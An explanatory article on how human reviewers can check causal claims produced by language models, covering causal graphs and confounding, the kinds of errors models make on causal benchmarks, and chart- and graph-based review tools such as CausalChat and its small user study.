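# Making causal claims produced by language models checkable by human reviewers

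## What is a causal claim, and what would it take to check one?

A causal claim is a statement that changing one thing would change another. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce causal claims whenever someone asks whether a drug will help, why sales fell or what a tax would do to smoking. A reviewer, who may be a doctor, a policy analyst or someone with no training in statistics, then has to accept, reject or correct the claim. Researchers have built several kinds of aid for reviewers. Some draw a model's claims as a graph that the reviewer can edit, some have models argue for opposing answers, and others link each claim to its evidence, compare it with the model's other claims or test it against data. All of these depend on older work, mostly from statistics and epidemiology, on what a causal claim asserts and what could count against it.

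A causal claim is that one thing changes another, not just that the two go together. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) defines a cause as something that changes an outcome when somebody perturbs it, and illustrates the difference with a hypothetical example. Many large studies find more bookshelves in the homes of people without gum disease, and the pattern is not due to chance. It arises because people with more money and education own more books and also see a dentist more often. Giving someone a bookshelf would not protect their gums, so bookshelves are not a cause. The association can still be useful for prediction, just as a smoker's yellow fingertips help a dentist guess who has gum disease.

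Notation distinguishes the two kinds of statement. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome Y among cases where X happens to equal x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y if somebody set X to x. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do notation, and Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, calls the first kind of question seeing and the second doing. No amount of observation alone can answer a question about doing. A shop's records show how much people bought at each past price, but the shop had reasons for changing its prices, and those reasons may not hold if it doubles the price tomorrow.

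### Exercise, sleep and mood

Suppose someone asks a model whether exercise is good for mood. The model answers that exercise improves sleep, that sleep improves mood, and that exercise affects mood only by way of sleep. As a diagram the answer looks like this:

exercise → sleep → mood

This is a causal graph, a diagram with variables as points and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each arrow, called an edge, represents one claim of direct causation. The graph is also a directed acyclic graph (DAG) because no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Exercise affects mood indirectly, through sleep, so sleep is called a mediator. A direct effect would need its own edge from exercise to mood.

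Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, defines do(X = x) as an operation on a model of this kind. A rule determines each variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors that the graph leaves unexplained. To work out do(sleep = 8 hours), one replaces the rule for sleep with the constant 8 and leaves the other rules alone. Mood changes because its rule takes sleep as an input, while exercise stays the same.

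A "direct" effect is one that does not run through another variable in the same graph, as Suzuki, Shinozaki and Yamamoto (2020) point out in *Causal Diagrams*. Exercise presumably affects sleep through something, perhaps tiredness, and a graph that included tiredness would have exercise → tiredness → sleep with no edge from exercise to sleep. Both graphs can be correct. The ban on loops is also a problem, because sleep affects mood and a low mood can keep people awake. Suzuki and colleagues solve this by using a separate point for each time, so that Monday night's sleep affects Tuesday's mood, which affects Tuesday night's sleep.

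The graph could also be wrong because it leaves something out. People with more free time may exercise more and also sleep better. Free time would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables move together even if neither causes the other. In an invented example, 100 people have plenty of free time and 100 have little. In the first group 80 people exercise, and in the second 20 do. Whether or not they exercise, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second sleep well. Exercise therefore has no effect on sleep in this example, yet 62 of the 100 exercisers sleep well (56 with plenty of free time and 6 with little), compared with 38 of the 100 non-exercisers.

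So P(sleeps well | exercises) is 0.62. To get the effect of *making* people exercise, one takes the result within each level of free time and averages over the levels according to how common they are:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

Here Z is the confounder and the sum runs over its values. The answer is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50, which is also the figure if nobody exercises. This calculation works only if somebody thought of free time and measured it, and if there are no other confounders.

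Nothing in the graph exercise → sleep → mood would remind a reviewer to consider free time. This is a general difficulty, because the strongest assumptions in a causal graph are its missing edges. In Pearl's 2009 account, an arrow only allows for an influence of some unknown size, whereas a missing arrow means zero influence. Pearl counts seven such assumptions in a three-variable chain. In the exercise example, four are missing arrows (exercise → mood, sleep → exercise, mood → sleep and mood → exercise). The other three are that each pair of variables has no omitted common cause, and free time would make at least one of these false. A reviewer who accepts the two visible arrows therefore also accepts seven unwritten assumptions.

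Suzuki and colleagues give the exact standard. An arrow from exercise to mood is correct if exercise directly changes the mood of at least one person in the population. Leaving the arrow out is a stronger claim, because it asserts that there is no such person. The word "only" is therefore the strongest claim in the model's answer. Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, recommend starting with every variable connected to every other and removing arrows deliberately, so that each missing arrow reflects a decision. When a model draws the graph, a reviewer generally cannot tell whether a missing arrow was considered or overlooked.

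An arrow in the graph also doesn't show whether an effect is positive or negative, or how large it is, so "exercise *improves* sleep" becomes "exercise affects sleep". A reviewer could approve every edge in the graph without checking whether exercise helps sleep.

### The forms in which models deliver causal claims

The smallest causal claim is an answer about one pair of variables. The prompt in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) offers four options: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, there is no causal relationship, or the model does not know. The first two options describe a direct influence and the third rules out any causal relationship, so a model whose answers followed the chain exercise → sleep → mood would have no correct option for exercise and mood. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026)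 uses a rating from −10 to 10 for whether one factor is "upstream" of another, and counts indirect influence as upstream, so the same chain would give exercise and mood a high score. A reviewer who sees only "exercise → mood: yes" needs to know whether the question counted indirect influence.

Whether a causal link exists and which way it runs are separate questions. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), a language model got the direction right in 93.3% of queries but existence right in only 66.4%, partly because the reference graphs do not show some plausible indirect causes as edges.

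Answers about pairs of variables can be combined into a full causal graph. Long, Schuster and Piché (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Build Causal Graphs?*, did this with GPT-3, an older model. For each ordered pair, they had it score one statement implying an arrow and another implying none. The number of possible arrows grows from 12 with four variables to 380 with twenty. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) describes a method that needs fewer queries. It asks once which variables have no causes within the set, then once per variable for its direct effects, so twenty variables take about 21 queries. But each answer determines what the procedure builds next, so an early mistake can spread.

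A causal ordering is a list of variables from root causes to final effects. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (2026) includes prompts for an ordering of seven variables, among them literacy, smoking and life expectancy, and then for a number expressing the total effect within each pair. An ordering alone does not imply that any variable affects another. The ordering "exercise, sleep, mood" rules out the three backward arrows but leaves all three forward ones possible, including the direct arrow from exercise to mood that the model's original answer excluded.

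Causal claims are harder to identify in prose. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, a 2026 paper on how models classify sentences, distinguishes explicit causal statements, with markers such as "causes" or "results in", from implied ones, such as if-then sentences, and from statements of correlation. "People who exercise sleep better" literally states a correlation, but in reply to "should I take up running?" it implies that exercise improves sleep, and the reader will probably act on that. A developer can instruct a model to make its causal claims clearer, though the model may not comply. Under the instructions in *CauProphet* (2026), an agent without data should describe the direction and plausible size of the main effects, give its assumptions and confidence, and name the data or experiments that a numerical estimate would need.

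Lastly, a model may hand over a finished data analysis. In the *CausalAgent* (2026) demonstration, the user uploads a file of protein measurements with a one-sentence request. The system returns a causal diagram and a report that names two proteins as master regulators and recommends them as priority targets for drug research. Much can go wrong between the file and the recommendation. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) separates four steps: recognising a suitable method, specifying the design, writing code that runs, and recovering the quantity the question was about. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. Seven models, including versions of Claude and Gemini, wrote 426 analyses that ran without error, and 15.5% of these either missed the reference estimate by more than half its value or yielded no usable estimate.

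### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable when a reviewer can tell what it asserts, what would count against it, and where to look. The first two conditions resemble two requirements that Pearl sets for causal assumptions in the 2018 paper. Transparency lets an analyst judge whether the assumptions are plausible, and testability lets an analyst or a machine determine whether they fit the available data. The third condition is more practical, because a reviewer with limited time needs to know which study, dataset or colleague to consult. A checkable claim can be false, while "exercise is good for you, and sleep plays a part" is probably true but gives a reviewer almost nothing to check.

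Specific variables help with all of this. Rodrigues and colleagues recommend "years of schooling" instead of "education". For the running example, *The Moderated Mediation Role of Depressive Symptoms and Physical Health* (Zuo and Yang, 2026) defines regular exercise as more than three sessions a week, each longer than half an hour and at least moderately intense, and measures depressive symptoms with an eight-question scale. Definitions like these make it clear what would refute the claim that exercise works only through sleep. The claim fails if people take up exercise and their symptom scores improve even though their sleep stays the same.

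A reviewer can hold a claim against four things: sources, the model's other claims, data and expert knowledge.

Published sources on exercise, sleep and mood are not fully consistent. Scott, Webb and colleagues (2021), in *Improving sleep quality leads to better mental health*, pooled 65 randomised trials with 8,608 participants and found that interventions which improved sleep also reduced depression, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. That is good evidence for sleep → mood, though therapy for insomnia might also improve mood in other ways. *Influence of physical exercise on negative emotions in college students* reports that exercise affects negative emotions both through sleep and directly, which contradicts the claim that it works only through sleep. Zuo and Yang put mood before sleep in their model, exercise → depressive symptoms → sleep. In survey data on 1,613 young Chinese adults,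 they attribute 66% of the effect of exercise on sleep to the path through depressive symptoms. But one of the eight questions on their depression scale is about insomnia, so the supposed mediator partly measures the outcome.

*Body and Mind Intertwined* (Hryniewicz, Barczak and colleagues, 2026) tested sleep as the mediator in 349 people, mostly students, and found no support for it except on one component of the sleep questionnaire, daytime dysfunction. The paper also warns that data from a single point in time cannot establish causal mediation, which applies equally to Zuo and Yang. A model could cite any of these papers to support some version of its answer, but the citation helps a reviewer only if they can find out which causal arrow the study tested and how.

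Reviewers can easily compare a causal claim with the model's other claims. Suppose one answer is that exercise improves mood only by improving sleep, and another is that a single workout lifts mood within the hour, before anyone has slept. One of the two answers must be wrong, but the contradiction does not show which.

Data can contradict the chain exercise → sleep → mood as a whole, because the chain implies that among people who sleep equally well, exercise gives no further information about mood. None of the seven hidden assumptions can be tested alone without an experiment, as Pearl notes in the 2009 survey, but together they have this testable consequence. Other graphs have no such consequence. If exercise is joined to sleep and free time points to both, every pair of variables has an edge. Pearl uses a triangle of this shape to show that observational data on its three variables can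 neither support nor refute it, so the resulting estimate rests entirely on the graph's assumptions.

That leaves people who know the subject, and they rarely all agree. Hartwig, Feeney and Davies (2025) write in *D-separation for applied researchers* that the correctness of practically any DAG of a real situation is open to debate. Experts also overlook things. Rodrigues and colleagues held a workshop where 20 patients, clinicians, researchers, health-service commissioners and industry representatives drew graphs of how online consultations affect the use of hospital services in England. The research team separately drew a graph from the literature. The final version had 15 confounders. Both groups had found seven of them, only the research team had found six, and only the workshop participants had found the other two, which were the patient's level of English and digital literacy. The facilitators'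 prepared questions included whether any common causes were missing and how confident participants were that two variables were *not* causally related. For a sleep specialist, the same questions would be whether anything besides free time might drive both exercise and sleep, and how sure the specialist is that a run does nothing for mood on its own.

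## How often are language models' causal claims wrong, and in what ways?

Language models' causal claims have no single error rate. A model got about 5% of its answers wrong on one 2026 test of formal reasoning, while more than 90% of the arrows that models drew in some large causal graphs were wrong. The kinds of error are easier to identify, and a reviewer can look for six. To illustrate them, suppose that the true graph is exercise → sleep → mood, and that free time affects both exercise and sleep.

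| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Reversed direction | The model answers that sleeping well makes people exercise. |
| Indirect effect shown as direct | An arrow runs straight from exercise to mood. |
| Omitted confounder | The graph leaves out free time, so exercise seems to help sleep more than it does. |
| Association promoted to a cause | People who exercise also read more novels, because both take free time, and the model answers that exercise makes people read. |
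| Invented mechanism | The model credits the better sleep to a hormone that exercise does not affect. |
| Missing edge | The graph has no arrow from sleep to mood. |

How much an error matters depends on the reviewer's purpose. In a causal graph, an extra arrow from exercise to mood does little harm if the question is whether to recommend exercise, but it misleads a doctor whose patient exercises and still can't sleep. A reversed arrow is usually worse. In a case from *NoisyCausal* (2026), a test of causal reasoning, a model's graph showed taking medicine affecting whether people have an infection, when infection actually leads people to take medicine. A reviewer who relied on that graph might conclude that withholding the medicine could prevent infections.

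### Too many arrows, or too few

Language models asked about one pair of variables at a time usually claim too many direct effects. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with about 2.5 million questions on whether one variable directly causes another. The correct answers came from six published causal graphs. The models wrongly answered yes for 40.0% of the pairs with only an indirect effect, 36.0% of the pairs where the direct effect ran the other way, and 28.2% of all other pairs with no direct effect.

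One graph with 186 variables accounts for more than 80% of the questions, so these percentages mostly describe that graph. Still, the models drew more false arrows for indirect effects than for other pairs in all six graphs, and for reversed pairs in five. True arrows are rare in large graphs, so even at a moderate error rate, false arrows outnumber them. On Hepar2, a medical graph, the larger models found 59% of the true arrows, but fewer than 9% of the arrows they drew were correct. Some of the "false" arrows may be real effects missing from the published graph.

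Stronger models make different errors when they build a causal graph from a document. They often miss arrows or add extra ones, but rarely reverse them. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (Saklad, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 292 academic papers that each contain a causal diagram. The diagrams were removed, and the models had to reconstruct them from the text. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, but even with a list of all the variables, it found only 54% of the arrows on average, and 58% of the arrows it drew were in the original diagram. GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse. The models reversed the arrow in under 1.1% of the relationships they found.

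In one of the papers, on farming in China's Qinba Mountains, the diagram has arrows from rainfall, sunshine and farmland to grain output. DeepSeek R1's graph left out sunshine and rainfall, though the model had mentioned rainfall in its reasoning. The graph also linked farmland to cash crops instead of grain and added an arrow from flexible loans to cash crops. Not every mismatch in this test is a mistake, since a diagram shows only what its authors chose to draw.

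The form of the question can change the result as much as the choice of model. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single question with three options: A causes B, B causes A, or neither directly causes the other. Llama-3.3-70B then found 80% of the true arrows instead of 8%, but it added so many false ones that its overall rate of wrong arrows roughly quadrupled. In an older test, *CLEAR* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gave six models questions about graphs that the prompt described in full. GPT-4 scored highest, at 60.5%. All six models did better on yes-or-no questions than on questions that required them to find every path or variable of a given kind. Finding every one is closer to what a reviewer needs when looking for omissions.

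### A graph for a study of statins

A graph for a real study needs the right variables as well as the right arrows. Aziz and Brookhart (2025), in *Can Contemporary Large Language Models Provide the Domain Knowledge Needed for Causal Inference?*, asked two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1, for a DAG to control confounding in a hypothetical study. The study would count cases of cardiovascular disease among adults who take statins, which lower cholesterol, and adults who do not. GPT-4o received four kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request with one example, one with step-by-step instructions, and one to reason step by step. o1 received only the plain request. Three runs of each combination of model and prompt gave 15 graphs.

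Aziz and Brookhart checked each graph for seven factors from a standard risk score: age, gender, race, smoking, diabetes, cholesterol and blood pressure. All 15 graphs omitted race, and seven of them included the other six factors. Six graphs omitted cholesterol, including all three from o1. Omitting cholesterol is serious because doctors prescribe statins to people with high cholesterol, who are already at higher risk. A study that ignored cholesterol would make statins look less effective than they are.

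The checklist is only a rough standard, because a risk score is a tool for prediction and a good predictor is not always a confounder. Counting the seven factors also doesn't check whether the arrows are correct. Aziz and Brookhart nevertheless argue that omitting race would probably bias results, given the known disparities in heart disease.

When the prompt included an example, six of the 31 sources GPT-4o cited over three runs also turned out not to exist, including four of the ten in one run. Statins are heavily studied, so the models had plenty of relevant text to learn from. They might do worse on an obscure treatment.

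### Direct and indirect effects

Some errors come from how the question is asked, so a better model would not fix them. *Causal Order* (Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a hypothetical perfect expert who knows the complete true graph but is asked about only two variables at a time.

Suppose exercise affects mood only through sleep (exercise → sleep → mood). The expert correctly answers yes when asked whether exercise affects sleep, whether sleep affects mood, and whether exercise affects mood. Somebody who draws an arrow for each yes will include exercise → mood, which is not in the true graph. If the question about exercise and mood had mentioned sleep as a possible step in between, the expert would have answered no.

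The number of extra arrows follows from the true graph:

extra arrows = Σ (variables that X affects − variables that X affects directly)

The sum runs over every variable X. Exercise affects two variables, but only one of them directly, so it adds one extra arrow. Sleep and mood add none. The number of extra arrows grows quickly with the size of the graph. In a chain of ten variables, the perfect expert would answer yes 45 times, and only nine of those answers would match real arrows.

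Vashishtha and colleagues therefore ask only for a causal order. The expert's three answers give the order exercise, sleep, mood, which is correct whether or not exercise also affects mood directly. If the list includes every common cause, an order is enough to estimate an effect, because a researcher can adjust for everything that comes before the cause. For example, if the order is free time, exercise, sleep, mood, a researcher estimating the effect of exercise on sleep adjusts for free time, as in the previous section's calculation.

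This does not help if nobody listed free time. A reviewer also still needs a graph to check whether exercise works *only* through sleep.

When language models are asked about variables two at a time, their answers often contradict each other. On a 20-variable medical graph called Child, GPT-4's answers formed more than 10,000 loops, and a graph with loops has no causal order. Vashishtha and colleagues reduced the problem by asking about three variables at a time and telling the model to avoid loops. Each pair then appeared in many questions, so they took the majority answer and used GPT-4 to break ties. With this method, the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo produced no loops on Child, and the resulting order reversed only one true arrow. But on a less familiar graph about nerve damage, it left 13 of the 22 variables unconnected.

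People made similar mistakes. Volunteers with science or engineering training but no background in causality produced an average of three loops on a seven-variable graph when they judged the variables in pairs, and none when they judged them in triples.

### Recall and inference

A model can make the claim "exercise improves sleep" by recalling it from its training text, where it appears many times, or by inferring it from evidence it is given. Recall is useful for well-known facts, but it reproduces any mistakes in the text and is little help with questions nobody has written about.

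In 2023 many researchers suspected that language models could only answer causal questions by recalling their training text. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *Causal Parrots* that models succeed when the causal facts were already in that text, and that they recite those facts. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) published a test called Corr2Cause, which replaces real variables with letters so that recalled facts don't help.

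A simple question of this type is whether A causes B, given that A correlates with B, B correlates with C, and A and C are independent once B is known. That doesn't follow, because the arrows could run A → B → C, C → B → A, or from B to both of the others. If A and C were instead independent without any condition, the only possible graph would be A → B ← C, and the answer would be yes. The test assumes that there are no hidden variables. The 17 models that Jin and colleagues tested did barely better than chance. Extra training on such questions helped, but the gains disappeared when the researchers changed the variable names or the wording.

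Models from 2026 do far better. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini instructions for a standard method of working out the graph, and it answered 95.6% of the Corr2Cause questions correctly. Accuracy overstates performance here, because the answer to 982 of the 1,162 questions is "no", so always answering "no" would score 84.5%. F1 is a stricter measure. It combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true claims it finds, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-5.4-mini's F1 was 0.85, or 0.89 when it wrote out the graph before answering.

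The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B was weaker. In one run it accepted only 27 of the 982 claims that do not follow, but rejected 61 of the 180 that do. New variable names or wording hardly changed its F1, so it did not share the main weakness that Jin and colleagues found in 2023. However, the questions are small, with at most six variables.

A model can also get a high score by using shortcuts. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) examined CLadder, a program from 2023 that generates yes-or-no questions from a causal graph and a set of probabilities. GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning scored 94.7%, but a simple statistical classifier scored 87% using surface features, such as the length of the question and whether the first probability was larger than the second. Deleting the description of the graph and the background conditions lowered the scores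 of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers deleted all the probabilities, which made the questions impossible to answer, the models still scored well above chance. Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

Deleting the graph may also have had so little effect because, without confounding, P(Y | do(X)) equals P(Y | X), so a model can answer a question about an intervention by comparing two observed probabilities. In *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 57.9% of the questions they randomly generated about interventions and counterfactuals had such a shortcut. They then built a test with fewer shortcuts and 18 types of question, on which GPT-5.4-mini averaged 46.1%. The same model scored 95.6% on Corr2Cause, so a good score on one test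 is weak evidence that a model will do well on another.

Clarke and colleagues also tried a separate test, CounterBench, where every leading model scored close to 50%, which is chance. That result is hard to interpret because the simple classifier scored 79.1% on the same test, which suggests that its questions contain surface patterns too, and because Dai and colleagues list it among the tests with ambiguous questions.

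### Graphs that the model may have seen before

Tests with real variables have a different problem. The answers may be in the training data, since researchers have used the same few published graphs since the 1990s. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4 only the names of some of these graphs and lists of their variables. It reproduced every arrow in three small graphs (Asia, Cancer and Earthquake), but none in four graphs that experts had published more recently.

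The same difference appears in ordinary tests. A method that builds a graph with a language model had an F1 of 0.93 on Asia, a graph about lung disease, and 0.54 on a newer graph of similar size about Alzheimer's disease. Memorization may not explain the whole gap, because the Alzheimer's graph would be hard for anyone to guess. The five experts behind it disagreed a good deal, and its creators kept any arrow that at least two of them supported.

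Other checks suggest that memorisation is real but limited to certain graphs. Kumar and colleagues tested 72 combinations of model and graph for signs of familiarity and found them in five, all involving a version of the Asia graph. Larger models also improved most over smaller ones on that graph. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (2026) reports that models could recall the variable names of the Sachs graph much better than those of five other graphs, and bases its main conclusions on the other five. *DMCD* (2026), which describes a method that combines a language model with statistical tests, reports no evidence of memorisation when the model was asked to complete sentences from the papers behind the test graphs and to identify those papers from the variables. Such checks can miss memorisation, though, because a model that cannot recite a graph on request may still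 have learned from it. Reviewers can expect more errors on subjects unfamiliar to the model than scores on the old graphs suggest.

### Why fluent explanations hide these errors

An explanation can contain any of the six errors and still read well. In a second case from *NoisyCausal*, a model estimated how much tutoring helps students pass an exam but left out student ability, which affects both who gets tutoring and who passes. The arithmetic looked sound, and a reviewer could check every number in the answer without finding the mistake, because the answer never mentions ability.

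A model's stated confidence is little help in spotting its wrong causal claims. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, more than 80% of the false arrows on indirect and reversed pairs had a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100. For the larger models, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about 45% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected by chance. Asking for brief reasoning did not solve this, and the prompt that combined reasoning with worked examples produced the most high-confidence false arrows.

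Checking the source may not show whether a claim is correct either. In the test by Saklad and colleagues, 85–90% of the arrows that models drew had some support in the paper's text, but only 17–33% matched an arrow in the paper's own diagram. A reviewer who searches the paper for a doubtful claim will therefore often find a passage that seems to support it.

Readers can also introduce errors. In a test of *iTAG* (2026), a method for generating text from a known causal graph, 11 people marked the causal relationships in the generated paragraphs. They sometimes marked a direct arrow where the graph had an intermediate step, because the wording had compressed two steps into one. This was uncommon, with a median of less than one extra arrow of any kind per graph. But iTAG is designed to make the text match its graph, and chatbot answers are not, so the error may be more common with them. For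 example, "Exercise lifts your mood" is an equally natural way to describe a direct effect and one that works entirely through sleep.

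## How can charts and editable graphs lay a model's claims open to a reviewer?

A chart can set a model's answers to several versions of one causal question side by side, so that a reviewer can see whether they agree. An editable graph shows the claims as arrows that the reviewer can reverse, delete or add. Researchers at Stony Brook University built two early tools of this kind. Zhang, Fitzgibbon and colleagues (2023), in *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing*, introduced the charts in a prototype they called a causal auditor. Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2024), in *CausalChat*, added the editable graph and tested the tool with students and experts. Both tools use GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the error counts may not hold for current models. Newer interfaces have kept the editable graph and mostly changed the information a reviewer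 can see about each arrow.

### Ten questions about one pair of variables

Both tools usually start from a graph that an algorithm inferred from data. Some of its lines have no arrowhead, because the data did not show which variable is the cause, and some of its arrows may be wrong. The reviewer picks two variables, and the tool sends GPT-4 ten questions about them.

In one example, Zhang and colleagues put ten questions to GPT-4 about two variables, the share of a county's residents in fair or poor health and life expectancy. Five questions treat poor health as the cause. One of these is whether a change in poor health causes a change in life expectancy, and the other four cover the combinations of high and low, such as whether more poor health causes lower life expectancy. The remaining five questions treat life expectancy as the cause. GPT-4 rates each on the scale in CausalChat's prompts,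 where 1 means "not significant", 2 "doubtful", 3 "significant" and 4 "highly significant". Zhang and colleagues ask so many questions because GPT-4 may get any one of them wrong, and a wrong answer will often conflict with some of the others.

The Causal Debate Chart shows the ten ratings as five pairs of bars. Each pair has one variable's rating as a cause on the left and the other's on the right. Despite its name, the chart does not involve a debate between models. In the general pair, poor health scored 4 as a cause of life expectancy, and life expectancy scored 2 as a cause of poor health. The table gives the five ratings for poor health as the cause, next to an invented set that contradicts itself.

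| Question | GPT-4's rating | Contradictory ratings (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Does a change in poor health change life expectancy? | 4 | 4 |
| Does more poor health cause higher life expectancy? | low | 4 |
| Does more poor health cause lower life expectancy? | high | 4 |
| Does less poor health cause higher life expectancy? | high | 1 |
| Does less poor health cause lower life expectancy? | low | 1 |

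GPT-4's ratings are consistent with each other. In the invented set, more poor health both raises and lowers life expectancy, while less poor health does neither. These ratings contradict each other, so a reviewer should not draw any arrow based on them. Long bars on both sides of the general pair would be harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the ratings contradict each other or that each variable affects the other over time, as sleep and mood do.

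A regular pattern shows only that the answers agree with each other. Suppose a model wrongly treats exercise as a cause of reading novels, when free time causes both. It would rate "more exercise causes more reading" and "less exercise causes less reading" highly and the other two combinations low, and the chart would look as regular as the one for poor health. The questions also don't distinguish direct effects from indirect ones, so a reviewer who drew an arrow for every long bar would draw extra arrows for indirect effects, as Vashishtha and colleagues' hypothetical perfect expert does.

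A correct claim can also have a short bar. In the 2023 tests, GPT-4 got the direction right in 103 of 110 queries, but its ratings were low. The median rating was 2 for the 68 queries that proposed a correct relationship and 1 for the 42 that proposed the opposite, such as better school grades causing more violent crime. A reviewer who rejected everything rated 2 or below would have rejected at least half of the correct relationships. Comparing bars with each other is therefore safer than judging one by its length.

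GPT-4 may also rate the same question differently on different occasions. In *CausalChat*, the journal version of the 2024 paper, Zhang, Kota and colleagues (2025) ask the model each question ten times and plot the most common rating. This makes the chart more stable but takes 100 queries per pair. It can also hide disagreement, because six ratings of 4 and four of 1 produce the same bar as ten ratings of 4.

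### Common causes, intermediate steps and edits

When the reviewer clicks on a bar, CausalChat opens another chart with possible confounders in red and mediators in green. GPT-4 proposes them, rates each as weak, medium or strong, and writes a justification that the reviewer can read in a separate panel.

A careful reviewer can spot when the model has confused mediators with confounders if the two are shown side by side. When asked in 2023 about access to healthy food and violent crime, GPT-4 named poverty as a strong mediator and socioeconomic status as a strong confounder, though these two variables are nearly the same. A researcher estimating the total effect of food access should adjust for confounders but not for mediators, because adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect.

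One of CausalChat's worked examples follows Lena, a fictional epidemiologist. Lena has drawn an arrow from education to the rate at which doctors dispense opioids, and is surprised that the effect is positive. None of the bars for this pair reaches the top rating, so Lena suspects a confounder. The tool proposes socioeconomic status, on the grounds that it affects both people's education and their access to clinics that dispense opioids. Lena then revises the graph.

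CausalChat's graph also shows things that a plain causal graph leaves out. Dotted lines mark anything from GPT-4 that data have not yet confirmed. An arrow's thickness shows the strength of the effect, and its colour shows whether the effect is positive or negative. The colours are easy to mix up, though. The 2025 paper's text gives red as positive, while one of its captions gives green.

In another example, a fictional car enthusiast wants a heavy car that uses little fuel, and opens the chart for the unlikely claim that higher weight causes more miles per gallon. Asked to explain the claim, GPT-4 suggests aerodynamic design as a mediator, and the user inserts it between weight and fuel economy. The new arrow from weight to aerodynamic design means that making a car heavier would improve its shape. Unless designers streamline cars *because* they are heavy, aerodynamic design is a separate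 cause of fuel economy. Zhang and colleagues present it as a design idea, and it is a reasonable one, but a reviewer should question the arrow from weight.

### A test with six students

Zhang and colleagues tested a reduced version of CausalChat on six university students with no expertise in epidemiology. The students took a tutorial and had to answer every question correctly in a quiz on causal graphs. They then received a graph of five variables for US counties: access to healthy food, poor health, the rate of primary care doctors, debt relative to income, and life expectancy. Lines without arrowheads joined nine of the ten possible pairs. For each line, a student could choose a direction, remove the line, or add a confounder or a mediator.

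The students worked through three stages, always in the same order, and resolved three lines in each. They first used a statistical score for how well the graph fits the data, then GPT-4's written answers to prepared questions, and finally the charts together with GPT-4's justifications. That gave 18 decisions per stage.

| Help | Wrong decisions | Confounders found | Mediators found | Average confidence rating |
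|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical score | 5 of 18 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4's text | 7 of 18 | 4 | 6 | 3.3 |
| Charts | 1 of 18 | 7 | 5 | 4.2 |

Students also worked faster with the charts, averaging 0.9 minutes per line compared with 3.3 minutes with the text. However, most of the gain in finding confounders and mediators came with the text, which raised the total from one to ten. The charts raised it to twelve. Students also felt more confident with the text than with the statistical score, even though they made two more errors with the text.

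Eighteen decisions per stage is a small sample. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the kind of help had no effect. For seven errors against one, that probability is about 0.04. For five against one, it is about 0.18, so the charts did not clearly beat the statistical score.

Even these figures are too favourable, because the test treats all 18 decisions as independent. Each student made three of them, and a student who misunderstands something may get all three wrong. The seven errors with text could have come from as few as three students. At most three students would then have improved, and a sign test, which counts students instead of decisions, would give a p-value of 0.25 at best. If all six students made at least one of the errors, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.03.

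The fixed order is a more serious problem. Before the students reached the charts, they had already made six decisions about the same five variables and had read GPT-4's text about some of them, so they might have done better by then with any kind of help. They also chose which lines to resolve at each stage. Zhang and colleagues think that the students took the easy lines first and left the hardest for the charts, which would make the result more impressive. That is plausible, but the earlier decisions could also have made the last three lines easier to resolve. Randomly assigning lines to stages and varying the order of the stages between students would have separated these explanations. Later experiments, including *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) and *Graphionale* (2026), compare graphs with text more directly.

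It is also unclear what counted as an error. Neither the 2024 paper nor the main text of the 2025 version identifies who decided the correct answer for each line, or on what basis. The variables describe real counties, and nobody knows the complete true graph for them. If the answer key mostly agreed with GPT-4, the study measured how easily students could work out GPT-4's opinion. Charts may well help with that, since the students had the same model's help in the text stage and still got seven decisions wrong. But this would not show that charts help people notice when the model is mistaken.

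A study of whether charts help reviewers check a model's claims has to include wrong answers from the model. Li, Appleby and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* with LinkQ, a tool that uses a model to turn a user's question into a database search and draws a diagram of the search. The researchers deliberately gave 14 experienced practitioners some questions that the model tended to get wrong. The practitioners often trusted the wrong results, especially when the diagram matched their own idea of how to search. Some made up reasons why a blatantly wrong result could be right.

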